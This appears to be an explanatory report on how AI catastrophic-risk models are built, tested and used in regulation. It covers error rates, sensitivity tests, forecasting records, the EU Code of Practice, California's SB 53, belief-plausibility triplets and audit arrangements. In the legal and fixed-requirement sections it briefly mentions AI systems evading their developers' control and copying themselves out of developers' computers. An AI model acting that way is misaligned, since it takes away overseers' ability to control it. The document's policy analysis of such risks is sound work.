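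Calculation errors are common even when people try hard to avoid them. Ord and colleagues cite studies in which hospitals got 1–2% of drug doses wrong, and a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* in which 11% of the statistical results contained errors. NASA lost a spacecraft at Mars in 1999 because two pieces of software used different units. AI risk models contain errors too. For example, the AMTAIR extract attached Carlsmith's figure of 0.208 to the wrong stage.

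*Can We Trust PSA?* compares ways of evaluating nuclear fault and event trees and finds that the usual method, which works from minimal cut sets, gives wrong results in a significant proportion of cases. One shortcut used in this method is to add the probabilities of the cut sets. In the earlier tree with theft, copying and a failed shutdown, this gives 0.15 instead of 0.14, a small error. But if theft and copying each had a probability of 0.8, it would give 0.8 instead of 0.48. Shortcuts that work for rare equipment failures can produce large errors with the higher probabilities in models of AI risk.

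Ord and colleagues accept that, in general, a flaw can make the true risk lower as well as higher than the estimate, but when a model gives a figure close to zero, there is almost no room for the truth to be lower. Carlsmith's 5% leaves room for both. If his argument had a 50% chance of being flawed, the total would be 3.5% if the risk given a flaw were 2%, and 12.5% if it were 20%. For estimates of this size, possible flaws make the figure less certain without showing whether it should be higher or lower.

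The formula matters most for claims that an AI system is very safe. Suppose a developer calculates a 0.01% chance that all its safeguards will fail. If there is a 10% chance that the reasoning is flawed, and a 5% chance that they all fail if it is, the overall chance of failure is about 0.5%, or fifty times the developer's figure. As with safety cases, a second argument would help much less if it relied on the same test as the first.

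### Testing the pieces

Workshop participants proposed several partial tests, each of which can catch a different kind of error.

In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst varies the inputs and watches what happens to the output. Suppose the three inputs of the toy model, originally 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, could plausibly lie in these ranges:

- Capability exists, 0.4 to 0.6: total risk from 0.016 to 0.024
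- Developer releases it, 0.2 to 0.6: total risk from 0.01 to 0.03
- Catastrophic harm follows, 0.01 to 0.5: total risk from 0.002 to 0.1

The third input deserves the most research. This test shows when a conclusion depends on a guess, and Jackson and colleagues warn that some models' conclusions may change a lot within the plausible ranges. The test can't show that a model leaves out a route to harm. The toy model doesn't include theft, for example, so its result stays the same however likely theft is.

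A second test is whether the inputs keep the same order of importance when different experts supply the numbers. SaferAI's Shapley values provide such an order. If "chance of success" comes first with one group and "number of attackers" with another, any advice about what to fix first depends on which experts the modeller asked. But experts can agree on the order and still disagree widely about the total. Suppose one expert thinks AI multiplies the number of attackers by 1.2, the attempts each makes by 1.2, their success rate by 1.6 and the damage per successful attack by 1.25. Another expert doubles each multiplier. Both put the success rate first and damage per attack second, but one expects total damage to rise about threefold and the other 46-fold.

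Trials can test a model's estimates for single steps. Researchers already run uplift studies in which novices attempt a hacking task with or without an AI system. Jackson and colleagues suggest comparing the results with the model's estimate for that step before adding them to the model, because an estimate that already includes the results can't be tested against them.

Small trials can settle only large disagreements. Suppose the model predicts that AI raises the success rate from 20% to 40%, and a trial with 50 people in each group finds 10 successes without AI and 12 with it. The measured rise is 4 percentage points, but its 95% interval runs from about −12 to +20, so the trial narrowly fails to rule out the predicted rise of 20 points. Even a large trial with volunteers wouldn't establish how criminals would do. A trial of one step also can't show whether the model combines the steps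 correctly. Testing that would require the same people to attempt several steps in a row.

Backtesting means running the model on past data and comparing its output with what happened. Of these tests, only backtesting could show that a model's estimates are too high or too low overall. But workshop participants pointed out that reports of damage vary widely between sources, and that databases rarely record whether AI played a part in an attack. For example, if victims reported 80 successful attacks in a year, and between a fifth and a half of victims report, the true number is between 160 and 400. A model that estimated 200 attacks would pass the test, and so would one that estimated 350.

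Backtesting hardly works for the catastrophe itself. A model that puts the risk at 1% a year gives a 90% chance of ten years without a catastrophe, and one that puts it at 0.1% gives a 99% chance. A decade without one would therefore barely favour the second model over the first. Near misses could provide more evidence, but people would have to record them and agree on how serious they were.

An ensemble is a set of models with different structures or assumptions. Differences in their results show the analyst which assumptions matter most. Agreement among them should raise confidence only to the extent that their errors are independent. For example, ten models that all ignore theft will all predict that banning releases removes the risk. Weather forecasters weight the models in an ensemble by how well each has predicted past weather, which gives better calibrated results than the raw set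 of forecasts. Models of AI catastrophe have no such track record, so analysts would have to weight them by judgment.

A model can also pass every test and then go out of date. Workshop participants suggested listing each model's assumptions and the evidence for them, and reviewing the model when something undermines an assumption. A new kind of attack or the release of a much more capable AI system would be a reason for a review. A yearly update could come too late in a period of rapid change.

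### How forecasts about AI have turned out

Forecasters' records are another source of evidence, because some of their predictions about AI can now be checked. The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament included several questions about what AI would be able to do by the mid-2020s. The institute compared the answers with events in 2025.

Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress. For example, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that an AI would reach gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by 2025, and the experts gave 8.6%. AI systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI did so in July 2025. Across this question and three others about AI benchmarks, the superforecasters on average gave the actual outcomes a probability of about 10%, and the experts about 25%.

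The experts did better on these questions, but there were only four, and they were far from independent. Anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to get all four wrong. The results are good evidence that both groups underestimated the pace of AI, but weak evidence about which group to trust on other subjects.

Forecasts over a shorter period have gone better. At the start of 2025, the website AI Digest asked several hundred people to predict the state of AI at the end of the year. Their typical forecasts for benchmarks were fairly close, but they expected only about half of the revenue that the leading AI companies later reported. They may have been better at predicting what AI could do than how quickly people would pay for it. A model of misuse needs forecasts of both capability and adoption, because attackers have to adopt a system before it adds to the damage.

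These records mostly test the first input of a model like Carlsmith's, the probability that powerful AI will exist by a given date. If experts still underestimate progress, their estimate of that input is probably too low. But concerned and sceptical forecasters disagree more about the later inputs, such as whether people could contain an AI that sought power, and no forecasts about those can be checked yet. Accuracy on the 2022 tournament's short-term questions doesn't settle the disagreement either, because the institute found no clear relationship between forecasters' accuracy and how likely they thought an existential catastrophe was.

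## What can be decided with such a model, and what are the alternatives?

A model can be good enough for some decisions even if nobody can test its estimate of the total risk. In their workshop paper, Jackson and colleagues argue that the quality of a risk model depends on its intended use. The same model may be adequate for choosing between safeguards but useless for deciding whether an AI system is safe to release.

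### Four uses

The least demanding use is ranking safeguards. Suppose two teams model the yearly damage from AI-assisted attacks on a country's hospitals. Team B's total is ten times team A's:

| | Team A | Team B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Damage through phishing | $30m | $240m |
| Damage through software flaws | $10m | $160m |
| Saved by email filters, which stop half the phishing damage | $15m | $120m |
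| Saved by backups, which cut all damage by a quarter | $10m | $100m |
| Saved by faster patching, which stops 60% of the damage through flaws | $6m | $96m |

Both teams put filters first, backups second and patching third. If the three cost the same and the government can afford only one, it should choose filters whichever team is right. But if filters cost $50 million a year, they are worth buying only if team B is right. The teams may also agree because they left out the same thing. If dishonest staff cause another $100 million of damage, and only backups reduce that damage, again by a quarter, then backups save $35 million or $125 million, depending on the model, and come first in both.

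A model can also help people choose what to measure. Filters that cost $50 million pay for themselves if phishing does more than $100 million of damage, so a survey of hospitals' phishing losses could settle whether to buy them, while a study of software flaws would not affect the decision. Rough numbers are often enough for choosing what to measure, because the analyst only needs to know which uncertain input could change the decision.

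Comparing two AI systems is harder, but some errors cancel out. If experts overestimate the number of attackers fivefold for both systems, the ratio of the two damage estimates is still right, although the difference between them is five times too big. Other errors don't cancel. If both systems solve every task in a benchmark, a model tied to that benchmark will produce the same risk estimate for both, even if one is much better at real attacks.

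Deciding whether a risk has crossed a threshold requires the strongest evidence, because the absolute figure matters. Suppose a government will accept at most a 1% yearly chance of an attack that costs over $1 billion. A model's central estimate is 0.3%, but plausible inputs give anything from 0.05% to 4%, so the government can't be confident that the risk is below its limit. Jackson and colleagues suggest using cautious assumptions and upper-bound estimates for this purpose. Many current models give lower bounds, which can show that a risk is above a limit but not that it is below one. The Bayesian network Jackson and colleagues proposed for cyber threats is meant for threshold decisions, and they expect the field to need different models for different questions.

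### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act obliges companies that provide the most advanced general-purpose AI models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks. To show that they comply, companies can use a Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. The Code is voluntary, and following it isn't conclusive evidence of compliance, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer*. The institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) dates the legal duties from August 2, 2025 and their enforcement from August 2, 2026.

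The relevant part of the Code is the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Companies that sign it have to consider at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons or accidents, loss of control, large cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation. For each risk, they commit to:

1. write scenarios
2. model the risk with "at least state-of-the-art" methods
3. estimate the probability and severity of harm
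4. decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin, and go ahead only if it is

A company can meet this requirement without a quantitative model. The chapter defines risk modelling as a structured process for specifying the pathways to harm, which a company can do in words. The estimates may also be qualitative, such as "moderate" or "critical". For the four listed risks, companies have to judge acceptability using tiers defined by what an AI model can do, and they can choose whether to include risk estimates in those tiers. A company could therefore model a risk in detail and then base its decision mostly on capability tests.

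The Code is more specific about capability forecasts. Companies have to give a range of dates or a probability distribution for when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have already reached. They may use surveys and pooled forecasts to make this estimate.

The chapter's glossary defines "state of the art" as the forefront of research, governance and technology, beyond best practice, but it names no modelling methods. Jackson and colleagues found no consensus on which methods qualify. A regulator who thought a company's verbal model was inadequate would therefore have little to compare it with.

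California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), took effect on January 1, 2026. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm has to come from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

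- gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

Most existing models of AI misuse don't estimate this risk. SaferAI's cyber models, for example, estimate the average yearly damage from human criminals who use AI. If 5,000 attacks a year cost $400,000 each, the yearly damage is $2 billion, but no single incident comes near the legal limit. The definition's oversight condition may exclude attacks that humans direct closely. The definition also sets no probability threshold for a "material" risk.

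SB 53 requires developers with revenue above $500 million to publish a framework describing how they set and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how they use third parties. When they release a new frontier model, they must publish summaries of their risk assessments. They must also send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months. None of these duties requires a numerical probability.

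No AI developer appears to have published a model that traces a catastrophic risk from an AI system's capabilities to a probability and an amount of harm. In late 2025, Touzet and colleagues found that the public estimates from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were largely limited to capabilities. In 2026, Jackson and colleagues still described companies' thresholds as mostly qualitative or based on capabilities. Developers may have done more in private. Under the Code, they give the EU's AI Office full reports but publish only summaries, and only when needed to assess or reduce the risk.

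### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) argues for having experts describe their uncertainty in some other way when the evidence is too weak to support a probability. He draws on a theory of evidence that the statistician Glenn Shafer published in 1976.

His main example is a six-sided die of which you have seen only three faces. One has a star and two are blank. You can describe your chances of rolling a star with three numbers:

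- Belief, the strength of the evidence for a star, is 1/6, because you know of one star among six faces.
- Plausibility, which is what remains after you subtract the evidence against a star, is 4/6, because only two faces are definitely blank.
- Probability is 1/3 if you assume that the unseen faces are like the ones you have seen.

For an AI catastrophe, Lohn suggests a "confidence triplet" [C, N, I]. C is an expert's certainty that there will be a catastrophe, N is her certainty that there won't, and I is her ignorance. The three add up to 1, and

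Belief = C

Plausibility = C + I

probability = C / (C + N)

An expert who says the chance of a catastrophe is 25% could mean [0.25, 0.75, 0] or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], and a minister who hears only "25%" can't tell which. In the first case, she considers a catastrophe fairly unlikely and assigns nothing to ignorance. In the second, she has almost no evidence either way, so a catastrophe has a Plausibility of 0.997.

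Lohn applies this to the adversarial collaboration between people concerned about AI and sceptics. The two groups' probabilities of catastrophe differed 250-fold, but their Belief in it could in principle have been identical. For example, the triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives a probability of 0.1%, and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives 25%. Groups with these triplets would disagree about the evidence against catastrophe and about how much they don't know. Nobody asked the participants for triplets, and Lohn thinks their stated reasons suggest that their Beliefs differed too.

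An analyst can also adjust a triplet for the expert's reliability. If an expert gives [0.2, 0.8, 0] and the analyst considers her 30% reliable, the first two numbers shrink to 0.06 and 0.24, and the remaining 0.7 is counted as ignorance.

To combine two experts, the analyst multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other. Take [0.1, 0.6, 0.3] and [0.3, 0.2, 0.5]:

- evidence for catastrophe (both for it, or one for it and the other ignorant): 0.03 + 0.05 + 0.09 = 0.17
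- evidence against: 0.12 + 0.30 + 0.06 = 0.48
- both ignorant: 0.15
- conflict (one for, the other against): 0.02 + 0.18 = 0.20

There are different rules for what to do with the conflict. Yager's rule adds it to ignorance. Dempster's rule drops it and divides the other three numbers by 0.8 so that they add up to 1. Both assume that the experts have independent evidence. If they have read the same articles, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, applied to all three numbers:

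| Rule | Combined triplet | Belief | Plausibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yager | [0.17, 0.48, 0.35] | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Dempster | [0.21, 0.60, 0.19] | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Logarithmic pool | [0.19, 0.38, 0.43] | 0.19 | 0.62 |

Wrongly assuming that experts are independent can have a large effect. If ten experts each give [0.15, 0, 0.85], both Yager's and Dempster's rules produce a combined Belief of 1 − 0.85¹⁰, or about 0.80. If all ten got their 0.15 from the same paper, the combined Belief should still be 0.15.

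Dempster's rule can also give absurd results when experts disagree strongly, as the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh pointed out. Suppose one expert assigns 99% to a catastrophe through misuse and 1% to a catastrophe through an accident. Another assigns 99% to no catastrophe and 1% to a catastrophe through an accident. The rule then assigns 100% to an accident, because it is the only outcome that both experts consider possible.

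Lohn acknowledges that the rules can give strange and varied results. He also accepts that people may be worse at judging Belief and Plausibility than probability, because they have had less practice, and that probability may turn out to be the best tool. He advises policymakers to keep asking for probabilities, but also to ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe.

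### Do decisions still need likelihoods?

The main objection is that choosing between actions requires comparing how likely their outcomes are. Suppose a government can reduce only one of two equally harmful risks. An expert gives cyberattack the triplet [0.05, 0.70, 0.25] and loss of control [0.02, 0.40, 0.58]. Cyberattack has the higher Belief (0.05 against 0.02), while loss of control has the higher Plausibility (0.60 against 0.30).

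The ranking of the two risks depends on how the triplets are converted to probabilities. Lohn's formula gives 6.7% for cyberattack and 4.8% for loss of control, but it ignores the size of the expert's ignorance. If the government instead splits the ignorance evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe, it gets 17.5% and 31%, which reverses the order. Any rule for choosing between the two risks has to deal with the ignorance somehow, and a critic can say that an expert who gives a probability has already done so, with more knowledge than the government has.

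Lohn could reply that the triplets are useful because they show the government that its choice depends almost entirely on what nobody knows. The government might then fund research on loss of control before it decides. An expert could also express her ignorance as a probability distribution, but Lohn thinks the evidence rarely justifies choosing a particular shape for one.

Jackson, Lohn and colleagues argue that scenarios without any quantification aren't enough to set defensible thresholds or compare policies. This objection applies more strongly to purely verbal scenarios than to triplets, which are at least numerical.

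### Fixed requirements

For some outcomes, a government may not want to weigh likelihoods at all. Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines, and found that all five combine probability estimates with fixed guarantees against events they treat as unacceptable. After the Browns Ferry fire, for example, American regulators required nuclear plants to separate or protect backup cables so that one fire couldn't disable them all, without anyone first having to show that such a fire was likely. A rule like this can deal with a common cause of failure even when nobody can estimate its beta factor.

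An equivalent rule for AI might require that no system can copy itself out of its developer's computers. It would be hard to prove that a system complies. Engineers can inspect the distance between two cables, but they have no blueprint of a trained AI model to check. Testing gives only statistical evidence, so checking the fixed requirement would again mean estimating a probability. If a system passes 1,000 independent tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or 3,000 failures in a million uses.

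Touzet and colleagues therefore want more research on AI systems whose safety developers can prove. Until such systems exist, regulators can set fixed requirements for things they can inspect, such as internet access or whether two safeguards rely on the same software. These rules may be stricter than necessary in some cases and miss dangers in others. Touzet and colleagues leave the decision about which outcomes are unacceptable to democratic deliberation.

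### Policies that work tolerably in many scenarios

Another approach is to look for a policy that does reasonably well however things turn out. Robert Lempert and colleagues at RAND developed a version of this called robust decision-making. The analyst runs a model under a wide range of assumptions, finds the conditions in which a proposed policy fails badly, and changes the policy to cope with them. Morphological analysis and cross-impact balances produce sets of scenarios without probabilities, so their results are easier to use in this approach than in a calculation of total risk.

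One simple way to compare policies is by regret, which is how much worse a policy does than the best policy for that scenario. Here are invented losses, in billions of dollars:

| Policy | AI progress is slow | Progress is fast and AI is easy to control | Progress is fast and AI is hard to control | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No limits on release | 0 | 5 | 100 | 90 |
| Staged release with outside review | 3 | 8 | 30 | 20 |
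| Ban on release | 20 | 40 | 10 | 35 |

Staged release has the smallest maximum regret of the three policies, although it isn't the best in any scenario. It costs $3 billion more than having no limits in the first two scenarios and saves $70 billion in the third, so its expected loss is lower than that of having no limits if the third scenario has a probability above 3/73, or about 4%. A ban would have a lower expected loss than staged release only if that probability were at least 46%. People who put the probability at 5% and at 40% could therefore support the same policy, and an analyst would only have to establish that it is between about 4% and 46%.

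Without any probabilities, though, the answer depends heavily on which scenarios the analyst includes. If someone added a scenario in which outside review delays a medical discovery, at a cost of $200 billion, staged release would have the largest regret of the three. Most people would leave that scenario out because it is very unlikely, but doing so relies on a judgment about probability. Human extinction causes a similar problem, because if the loss assigned to it is large enough, it determines the choice however improbable it is.

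### Who builds the models and who checks them?

Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers should build the risk models, independent experts should audit them, and regulators should compare the results with limits set in advance. Developers know the most about their systems but have a commercial reason to report low risks. Participants in a workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe accepted that developers might build at least the basic models, provided that outsiders could challenge and extend them with their own information.

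Outside review is popular among experts. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts on 27 possible measures. Depending on the type of risk, 70–86% agreed that risk assessments before release would be effective, and 62–87% said the same of third-party audits. These opinions concern audits in general and don't show that auditors could judge a risk model for an event that has never happened.

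Independence is also hard to achieve. An evaluator whose income depends on a developer may hesitate to criticise it. Workshop participants therefore thought that no organisation should both advise a developer and audit it, and Jackson and colleagues raise the possibility of assigning evaluators at random. The EU Code defines independent evaluators as having no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. It also normally bars developers from delaying publication of findings from post-release tests by more than 30 business days. But strict conflict-of-interest rules would exclude some of the few people who understand both AI and the relevant field.

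Reviewers need to see the model, but a detailed description of how to attack a power grid could help an attacker. The workshop proposed tiered disclosure, in which the public would see the general findings and trusted technical bodies would see detailed scenarios and numbers. Some participants thought that a model's structure was often more useful to share than its parameter values, which are more sensitive and harder to apply elsewhere. But outsiders who see only the structure can't check the estimate. In the toy model, they could point out that theft is missing but couldn't tell whether the developer had put the chance of harm after release at 0.1 or 0.001.

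Developers may also keep quiet about a danger they haven't yet fixed, because they could be sued. Workshop participants suggested a safe harbour, meaning legal protection for those who report risks in good faith. Protection that is too broad might also shield careless developers. Another option is for a neutral body to collect reports, as NASA does for aviation safety.

The most ambitious proposal is an international assessment body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which compares independently built models and publishes a joint view. For AI, such a body could show which conclusions hold across models and where the models differ. But the IPCC works by consensus, and Jackson and colleagues say that this has exposed it to pressure from governments that prefer low estimates. An AI panel would face similar pressure from governments and companies. A smaller expert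 body might work faster, but governments and companies might be less willing to trust it or give it information.

Speed is a serious problem for an AI panel. The IPCC's main assessments come out years apart, whereas SaferAI's October 2025 estimates for "current AI" were out of date within a year. The panel would also have no track record to check its models against, so it could give official backing to an error that all the models share.
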